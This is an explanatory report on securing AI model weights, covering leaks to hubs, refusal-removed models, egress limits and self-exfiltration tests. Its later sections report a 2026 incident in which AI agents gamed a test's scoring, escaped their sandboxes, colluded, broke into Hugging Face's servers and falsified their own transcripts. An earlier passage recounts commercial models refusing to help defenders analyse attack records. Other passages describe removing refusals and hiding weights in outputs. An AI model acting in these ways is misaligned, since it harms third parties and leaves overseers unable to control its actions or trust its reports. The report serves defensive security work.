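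In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude from a simple request. It found moderation of any kind on only 3% of tools (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's high commissioner for children then referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

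A leading lab would probably get a faster response than the people in those images did. It has lawyers, a clear claim to the files and a strong reason to complain within hours. But it would still have to find the upload, and an altered copy under an unfamiliar name could stay up for a long time.

### Models with their refusals removed

Hugging Face hosts more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". They are mostly modified versions of models that their developers chose to publish, not leaks. They still suggest what would happen to a leaked model, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals in the same way.

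In 2024 Andrew Arditi and other researchers found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Others have since automated the removal of refusals, known as "abliteration". The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, an American research centre, counted about 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to PureSource News.

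The danger depends on what the model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, one of the models people have modified in this way, on known flaws in web browsers. Stokel-Walker reports that the model wrote a working attack in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering finished models to everyone was different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replied that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine", which people don't have to use for harm. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn".

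When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models' safety rules made them refuse to help staff analyse the records of the attack. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model in the same series, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The incident is a good argument for open models that defenders can run themselves, but a weaker one for removing refusals altogether, since the reports indicate that an ordinary open model was enough.

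Hugging Face could reasonably allow general-purpose models that don't refuse requests and ban those advertised for attacks, but Stokel-Walker found several models on the site whose publishers openly marketed them for offensive hacking.

### Should hubs check large uploads first?

The best time to stop a leak on a hub is before the first download. A hub could ask publishers to prove who they are before they upload a very large model, or hold the model back until someone has reviewed it. Even a one-day delay would probably have let Microsoft withdraw WizardLM 2 before anyone copied it.

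An identity check might well have deterred the person who leaked miqu, who worked for a known customer and could have faced consequences. It would do less to deter a professional thief with a false identity. It would not have stopped the first release of LLaMA, which spread through BitTorrent, although it might have kept some copies off the hubs. It would at least require a person to answer for any account an AI agent used to upload weights. Hugging Face currently jokes, in a security notice addressed to AI agents, that they could "dump your weights" on the site.

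The size at which checks should start is hard to choose. The largest LLaMA model was about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a 70-billion-parameter model like miqu is about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 500-gigabyte threshold would have missed both, while a 30-gigabyte threshold would have caught them but also covered any ordinary 20-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. The strongest closed models today are probably much larger than miqu, so a 500-gigabyte threshold could still catch an uncompressed copy of one while affecting few publishers.

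Reviewing every new repository would be expensive but possible. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 public model repositories between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 50 full-time reviewers working every day. The bigger problem is that they might not learn enough in ten minutes to recognize a leaked model. They would have spotted the supposed Anthropic model because its page names Anthropic, but they would have learned very little from miqu's name.

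Stricter checks would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some researchers have good reasons to publish anonymously, such as a hostile government or a journal that hides authors' names from reviewers. A small developer lacks the resources to wait weeks for approval or argue with a hub's lawyers. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face argues that open development spreads power more widely, but admits that it allows less control over risk.

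Europe's experience with copyright filters is another warning. The EU adopted rules in 2019 that pushed large platforms to filter uploads, but Moody (2026), in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, reports that most governments have not even tried to specify how the filters should work. This is hard partly because a filter has to allow legal uses such as quotation and parody. A list of hashes for closed models avoids that problem, since nobody outside the lab has a legitimate reason to publish an exact copy.

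Hubs could start with that list, which would add almost no work for honest publishers. They could also delay very large models from accounts with no history, just long enough for someone to read the page and contact any lab named there. This would not affect established publishers such as Moonshot. A newcomer would wait a day or two, which is minor for a model that took months to train but irritating for someone who only wants to share a compressed copy of a model that is already public.

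## What keeps a lab's weights from being sent out?

The lab that holds closed weights is the best place to stop them from reaching a hub. It can keep the weights on an isolated network, limit how much data leaves that network, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. With a tight enough data limit, copying out a very large model would take years. But a tight limit is hard to keep when a company sells access to a model, because it has to send out a lot of text. Labs have announced many such controls, most of which outsiders can't confirm.

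### Why the lab matters more than the hub

Closed weights can reach a hub only after somebody has copied them, and whoever has the copy can post it elsewhere or keep it for their own use. A thief working for a government or a competitor would probably keep it, so it would never reach a hub.

The lab can act before any copy of the weights exists outside it. It decides which people and machines can read the weights, and it controls the network they would have to cross. The size of the files also helps. A leading model's weights may take up a terabyte or more, so a limit on outbound data that would barely slow the theft of a password list can make stealing the weights impractical.

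The same protection has to cover every copy. Miqu leaked through an employee of one of Mistral's customers, so a limit on Mistral's own network would not have stopped the leak.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, grades a lab's security by the attackers it could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels as follows.

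| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers |

Level 5 security is meant to stop an attacker that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

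The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, so it describes what labs should start building rather than what they have now.

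### What the SL5 Standard requires around the weights

In the draft's design, a lab does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network is a smaller one, the weight enclave, for the weights and the machines that use them directly. The main rules for the enclave are:

- Each enclave stays in a single building, and no network connects it directly to another enclave.
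- Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run there. Researchers can't write code and try it out on the spot.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave in a given time.
- Anything too big for that limit has to leave on an encrypted disk or other physical device.
- Two authorised people have to approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have the highest of the lab's five clearance levels.

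The hardware limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, is the most important of these for a very large model, because it still works if the others fail. An intruder who took over the enclave's computers without being noticed still could not send data out faster than the hardware allowed.

Some other requirements are beyond current technology. The draft calls for AI chips that resist physical tampering and hide the weights from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks.

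The design also suits only some uses of a model. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A lab couldn't sell access to a model over the internet from a network with no outside connection.

The draft treats an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at such systems to later versions. Many of the existing measures would still help. For example, an egress limit slows the transfer equally whether a spy, an employee or the model is sending the data.

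### How long would a model take to leave?

The basic calculation is:

time = size / permitted rate

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or 1,000 days (nearly three years) at 1 gigabyte a day. The table also includes a 35-gigabyte model, about the size of miqu at 4 bits per parameter, and a 2.8-terabyte model, the upper estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

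| Permitted rate | 35 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 seconds | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 47 minutes | 22 hours | 62 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 3.5 days | 100 days | 280 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 35 days | 1,000 days | 2,800 days |

These times assume that the thief needs the whole model, sends data at the full permitted rate without interruption, and has no other way to get the weights out. Compression shortens the times, so a lab needs to leave a margin when it sets its limit.

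The limit also has to apply to the lab's total outgoing traffic. If it allowed each server 1 gigabyte a day, 1,000 servers could send out a terabyte a day. Rinberg and colleagues similarly warn about an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a small part of the model from each.

If copying the weights takes minutes, nobody has time to intervene. If it takes days or weeks, the lab's security staff have a chance to notice and stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the copy is finished. Such a long delay protects the lab's business more than it protects public safety, because a model that can help with cyberattacks may still be dangerous after newer ones have overtaken it.

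An egress limit does little to stop small files from leaving. At 1 gigabyte a day, a typical 168-megabyte adapter could leave in about four hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for ordinary work, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

### Customers' answers have to leave too

A limit of 1 gigabyte a day is generous for a small research team but far too low for a popular service. A 500-token answer is roughly 2 kilobytes of plain text, so 1 gigabyte holds about 500,000 answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would need 200 gigabytes. An attacker who could use all 200 gigabytes each day could copy out a 1-terabyte model in five days.

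A lab can tighten the limit if it sends less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combining many results into one. In April 2026 researchers proposed compressing the ordinary text output as well. If compression cut the text to a tenth of its size, the lab could cut the limit to a tenth too, and stealing the weights would take ten times as long. The gain is smaller if the attacker can also compress the weights, because it depends on how much more the text shrinks than the weights do.

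Even with a tighter limit, an attacker can still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as an answer full of numbers, but not careful ones.

### Checking that an answer really came from the model

Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to detect data hidden in a model's answers. It relies on the model's choice of words being repeatable. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token.

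The check has three steps:

1. The lab fixes the seed for each answer, so the server that writes it has no free choice.
2. A separate, trusted server runs the same model over the finished answer and works out which token the seed should have produced at each point.
3. It flags answers containing tokens that the model and seed can't plausibly explain.

Suppose the model gives "blue" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance, and the seed selects "blue". If the answer contains "grey" instead, an ordinary reader would notice nothing, but the trusted server would detect the mismatch. Honest servers sometimes produce mismatches too, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The method therefore allows for these small differences when it estimates how likely each token is. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the small amount of variation that honest servers also produce.

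The team tested the method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the share of the traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. With 1 terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. At a million checks a day, staff could have to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

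Rinberg and colleagues describe the check's overhead as minimal. A model can typically check a finished text 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write one, because it can process all the tokens at once. At that speed, checking every answer would still take very roughly a tenth to a third as much computing as writing them, so keeping the overhead low probably depends on checking only a sample. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but for a model the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token. The check also finds ordinary software faults, which gives a lab another reason to run it.

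The method detects a server whose output differs from what the model would normally write, so it would miss a model that reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour. In that case, the trusted server would run the same model and get the same answer. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab has to protect as carefully as its other copies.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have announced

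Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025 as part of stronger security for the release of Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and explained that, because the weights are so large, stealing them under the limits would take a long time. It expected to lower the limits over time, until staff would be very likely to detect a theft before it finished. It also required two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic did not give the permitted rate in the announcement, so outsiders can't put its limit into the formula above. It aimed these measures mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state, a much less demanding goal than level 5.

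Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect a model, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Using RAND's levels makes the framework's goals easier to compare with other labs' goals than listing its own tools would. But the recommended levels are targets, so outsiders can't tell from them which controls are already working.

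### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has described its changes in the most detail, because its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and it had to explain how it would prevent a repeat. The test workloads had no direct internet access, but they could reach internal services that did. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, sets out several changes to its research networks:

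- It is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, and closing indirect routes through shared services.
- High-risk workloads can't reach the internet, directly or indirectly. They can use only a service that holds saved copies of web pages.
- Separate firewalls enforce these rules, and a workload can't change the boundaries of its own network.
- Monitoring looks for signs of stolen data and for unusually large transfers, even on approved connections.

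These measures make it harder to send anything out, including weights. About weights specifically, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the company is "further controlling access to model weights".

The restrictions went further in October, when OpenAI announced that its leading models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models' findings included ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one) and new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but they show that a lab can't assume a network is offline just because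 the lab designed it to be.

In November OpenAI described what happens if a model gets through anyway. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails.

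Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the egress limit. At 100 megabits a second, about 0.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, or about 0.04% of a 1-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits a second, about 44 gigabytes could leave, still only about 4%.

Deciding to stop the model may take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In one hour, 45 gigabytes could leave at the slower rate and 4.5 terabytes, enough for the whole model, at the faster one. A lab therefore still needs a low rate limit even if it can stop the model quickly. Halting the model's output also wouldn't stop an employee who was copying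 the files.

### Announced controls and audited ones

Nearly everything known about these controls comes from the labs. Their accounts may be accurate, and a lab that misled the public about its security would risk serious damage if a leak exposed the deception. But outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether a control covers every server or would withstand a skilled attacker.

The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the July incident, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the models behaved as they did. These outside reviews did not cover the controls that OpenAI introduced afterwards.

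In November OpenAI went further and began giving outside assessors access on its own premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. This could reveal a lot about whether OpenAI would notice a model misbehaving, but it is different from testing whether a terabyte of weights could be sent out of the company.

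Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models gets a formal review at least once every 12 months. Reviewing a policy doesn't test whether the controls work, but a formal security audit comes closer. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common kind, an independent accountant checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit is better evidence than an announcement, but it tests the controls the company has chosen to describe and may not include a realistic attempt to steal a model.

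A lab has good reason not to publish its exact limit on outgoing data, since an attacker could use the number to plan a theft. It could still let an auditor test the limit in private. The auditor could try to send out a file of random numbers as large as the model, then publish only whether the limit held and how quickly staff noticed. The SL5 Standard already includes regular tests of this general kind, though each lab chooses how often to run them.

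### Researchers need to move large files

The most practical objection to strict limits is that they get in the way of research. Staff copy models between clusters, compare versions and send large results to colleagues. If a limit regularly stops legitimate work, people will ask for exceptions, and weights could leave the lab through any of them.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals all happen inside the enclave that holds the weights, where large transfers between machines don't count towards the limit. Only the results, which are usually small, would leave. Experiments that AI models design and run would take place on the wider research network outside the enclave, where the rules on code are looser.

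This arrangement makes it hard to train one model in several places, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. A full set of updates for a trillion parameters is about a terabyte at one byte each, so a single exchange would take nearly three years at 1 gigabyte a day. The draft suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical disks, but it calls this speculative and says such training may not be feasible under its rules. A lab that already trains across several sites would have to give up a lot to comply.

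OpenAI's experience suggests that even less drastic measures are burdensome. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A lab that expects its competitors to carry on without such measures has a strong incentive to relax its own, which is a good argument for applying the same rules to all labs.

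### An approved way out for open models

Some labs keep their strongest models private and publish others. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Such a lab can't block all weights from leaving, and someone could send out a closed model through the route meant for open ones, by mistake or on purpose.

The safest answer is to keep that route off the research network altogether. Combining the SL5 Standard's rules with the signing and ancestry tests that already exist, a lab could release a model in four steps:

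1. Inside the enclave, staff compare the model with the lab's closed models. If its weights match one of them too closely, the release stops.
2. Two or more people from different teams approve the release. They approve the hashes of particular files, so nobody can swap in another model afterwards.
3. Staff copy those files to an encrypted disk and carry it to a separate release system. The egress limit on the enclave stays in force throughout.
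4. The release system checks the hashes again, signs the files and uploads them. It has the password for the lab's account on the hub but no connection to the enclave.

With this separation, an intruder on the research network can't use the lab's hub account, and an intruder on the release system finds only models the lab was about to publish. The delay is small compared with the months it takes to train a model.

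Requiring several people to approve a release protects against one dishonest or careless employee. The SL5 Standard suggests enforcing this with cryptography, so that no one person holds everything needed to release the weights. Two people can still conspire, and the US government guidance that the standard builds on recommends rotating the duty to make that harder. Approvers can also approve a release without checking it properly. Microsoft published WizardLM 2 before anyone had run a required safety test, so the release system should refuse any file that lacks approval or a signed test result.

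The same route makes it harder for an AI system that has taken control of the research network to send weights out, because it can't carry a disk to another room. It might still trick people into approving the wrong files, so the approvers should check the hashes on a computer that the research network can't reach.

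## What is known about AI systems copying themselves out?

In tests, AI agents have broken into computers and started working copies of open-weight models on them. No published finding shows a closed model copying its own weights out of its developer's lab. The closest real event was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and put private data in public repositories. The archive they posted was tiny compared with a leading model's weights, and the agents seem to have been trying to cheat on a test rather than escape.

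### What self-exfiltration requires

Threat models of self-exfiltration generally include five requirements. A hub could supply some of them.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What a hub supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | The system has to be able to read its own files | Nothing, if the model is closed |
| A way out | The files have to leave the lab's network | Nothing, if the lab blocks the connection |
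| Storage | A leading model may take up a terabyte or more | A lot, since this is a hub's main service |
| Computing power | Weights do nothing until a large enough machine runs them | A little |
| Avoiding shutdown | People will try to stop the copy when they find it | Very little, since the hub can close the account |

A model normally can't read its own weights. When it works as an agent, it writes commands that a separate computer carries out. At OpenAI, this computer is often a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The weights are on the machines that run the model, so an agent can have complete control of the computer it is working on and still have no way to read its weights.

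A hub stores and distributes files. If people downloaded a model before the hub removed it, destroying every copy would be very hard. But a model in a repository isn't running, and whoever downloads it decides whether to run it and what for. A closed model that put itself on a hub would therefore pose much the same danger as one that an employee had leaked. The lab would also learn from the public page that its weights had got out. Hugging Face runs some programs for its users, but this hosted computing is limited and the company can switch it off.

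### RepliBench, the 2025 baseline

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early set of tests for these abilities. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting weights out, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running.

The models of the time could do many of the separate steps, such as renting cloud computers and copying weights from a lightly protected system. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models it tested was a credible threat, but that they were improving quickly.

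Self-exfiltration requires every step to work, so success on separate tasks can make a model look more capable of it than it is. If the chances are independent, a model with an 80% chance of success in each of the four areas has only a 41% chance of succeeding in all of them. Testing the whole process is therefore more informative.

### Palisade's test of the whole process

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research published a test of most of the process in *Language models can autonomously hack*. The group told agents to break into a computer, copy a model's weights onto it, along with the instructions and software that let the model act as an agent, and start the copy. The agents then checked that the copy answered requests.

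Palisade had planted security flaws in the target computers, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). The table gives the main results.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Alibaba) | Its own | 6–19% |

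The two closed models had no access to their own weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains, so Palisade had them set up a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can already download, instead of copies of themselves. The 81% is therefore evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can break into a poorly secured computer and get a large model running there. The test did not measure whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

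The Qwen models did copy themselves, but this was not an escape from a lab because Alibaba had already published their weights. The danger is that an open-weight model could spread across other people's computers and use their hardware. The smaller of the two Qwen models did better, possibly because it came from a newer version of Qwen. It needed only one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020.

A successful copy could attack another computer and copy itself again. For the closed models, the 81% applies only to the first break-in, because the copy that takes over is a Qwen model. Suppose that copy succeeds 33% of the time, like the better of the two Qwen models. With one attempt at each step, the chance of two successes in a row is 0.81 × 0.33, or about 27%, and the chance of three is about 9%. If Claude could reach its own weights and copy itself instead, the chance of three in a row would rise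 to 0.81³, or about 53%. These figures don't predict how far a real copy would spread, because it could make many attempts.

### Why some experts were not alarmed

Security experts who spoke to Live Science had several objections. According to *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers told the models to copy themselves, gave them the tools and pointed them at computers full of flaws. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the test was closer to an automated break-in than to a new form of machine life. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are programs that spread by copying themselves from one computer to another, have existed for decades.

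They also pointed to the size of the files. The weights in one version of the test took up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data around a company's network would probably attract attention. Watkins considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to copy itself, because of the resources it would need. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents for the kinds of attack they already carry out.

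Palisade argues that the trend matters more than the current limits. Within a year, the success rate of Anthropic's best model rose from about 6% to 81%, and that of OpenAI's best rose from 0% to 33%. Both companies have since released stronger models, so even the later figures are probably out of date.

The objection about size is sound for the largest models but weaker for those tested. At 100 megabits a second, 119 gigabytes takes about two and a half hours to send. A company that watches its network closely might notice in time, but many companies don't watch that closely.

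Another fair objection is that Palisade told the models what to do. The Decoder likewise describes the experiment as a test of whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to. Live Science cites a September 2025 study that argued that the ability to copy itself does not make a system dangerous, and that its goals, independence and access to tools and networks matter far more.

The objection about planted flaws is weaker now. Two months after Palisade published its results, OpenAI's agents broke into a working company that had not planted any flaws.

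### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

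The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages through a shared internal service and to get onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the researchers work at METR and one at Redwood Research.

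About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, that lacked the usual safeguards.

OpenAI and the reviewers explain the motive slightly differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce every flag within hours, well before they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

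This conclusion relies partly on an AI system that read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged that about 60 mainly wanted the scoring program and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records, but in either case the agents were trying to pass a test. The reviewers did not have time to check the AI system's judgements in detail.

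They were also mistaken. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

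### Public models were apparently untouched

People who download models most need to know whether the agents changed any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its own published software and found it clean.

When Hugging Face published this on 16 July, it didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it or whether they had taken data from customers or partners. But OpenAI's later account is consistent with it. In one case an agent altered a separate branch of a private code repository and proposed merging the change into the main version. The proposal was closed before anything from it reached the live site.

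The agents could probably have done more harm than they did. They had found working access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users, with permission to change files. If those users had published popular models, an agent could have replaced those models. A signature made with a key kept outside the hub would have exposed the change, but only to downloaders who checked it.

### What the agents stored on the hub

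The agents did store data on Hugging Face. One took a private 16-megabyte archive of test material from the company's systems and posted it in parts to a public dataset. Others copied a few rows of private data into public datasets. Wijk and colleagues add that some agents passed files to one another through datasets on the hub. The agents also kept material in a stranger's account at another storage service, which OpenAI does not name.

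AI agents can therefore use a public hub as outside storage without anyone setting it up for them. But the amounts of data were very small. The table compares the archive with a larger private file that the agents downloaded, the weights from Palisade's test, and a 1-terabyte model. The last column shows how long each would take to leave a network that limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day.

| Data | Size | Share of a 1-terabyte model | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
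|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Archive posted on the hub | 16 megabytes | 0.0016% | 23 minutes |
| Private file the agents downloaded | 731 megabytes | 0.07% | 18 hours |
| Weights in Palisade's test | 119 gigabytes | 12% | 119 days |
| A large closed model | 1 terabyte | 100% | 1,000 days |

It would take 62,500 archives of that size to hold a 1-terabyte model. The archive is even smaller than a typical LoRA adapter.

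The archive also came from Hugging Face, so posting it there does not show that the agents could send a large file out of OpenAI. They did get out at least one of OpenAI's own secrets, a signing key from an internal service, which OpenAI found had reached an outside site. An egress limit would not stop something as small as a key.

### Could the agents reach any weights?

Neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers appear to have said whether the agents could have read a model's weights. OpenAI's technical report mentions weights when describing what the company did afterwards. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

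OpenAI might have done this because it feared the agents could reach the weights, or because it wanted to stop its own staff from running a dangerous model again. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had deactivated the model and closed it to researchers, which fits the second explanation. The new promise of tighter control over access to weights is just as ambiguous, since a company might make it after any serious break-in.

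The lack of a statement is not evidence either way about whether the weights were safe. OpenAI may have checked, found nothing and seen no reason to mention it, or it may prefer not to discuss where it keeps its weights. Its summary of the incident says that customer data and products were unaffected, but this doesn't cover the weights.

By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters (a group of connected computers) and reached passwords and keys stored in the cloud. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents work. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether anything there could have given the agents access to the weights.

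OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The leaders handling that response did not realise how important the messages were.

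After the restart, the agents got back online on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came on 19 July. In those 11 days, a connection of 100 megabits a second could have carried out about 12 terabytes, enough for about 12 copies of a 1-terabyte model. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would have reduced that to 11 gigabytes. There is no evidence that the agents had any weights to send. If they had, the limit on outgoing data would have mattered far more than how quickly staff could stop the agents, because for most of that time nobody knew they needed to be stopped.

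### What the outside review could check

The review by METR and Redwood Research is the best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it was not designed to answer questions about weights.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The review gives 26 June as the formal start of the period it covered, though nearly all the records it used date from 7 July or later. Either way, the period ended six days before the agents' administrator access to the research cluster set off the alert. The agreement also excluded how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

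Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what each agent thought and did. Many ran to millions of tokens, too much to read in that time, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

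Most transcripts also had small gaps. In about 7% of them, the agent had falsified part of the record, which then showed a different command from the one the agent ran, or output that the command had not produced. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but a more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

Twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts looked for behaviour such as deceiving people, tampering with records, attacking other targets and helping other agents. None looked specifically for attempts to read or copy weights. The agents in the transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, so a large joint project to copy weights would have been hard to miss, but a brief attempt by one agent could easily have gone unnoticed.

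The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions is clear from the report. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Did the agents want to get out?

The agents left their sandboxes to find information that would help them pass a test, and the messages and reasoning that the reviewers quote are almost entirely about the test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents wanted to copy themselves.

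Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them and end their runs, because the results might help others to cheat. One agent had approval for such an experiment only if it accepted what the others called "permadeath", and it went ahead. This apparent lack of self-preservation is weak evidence about how agents would treat their weights, because all the agents on the same model shared one set of weights, and the end of one run did not affect them. An agent might willingly give up its own run and still object to losing the model.

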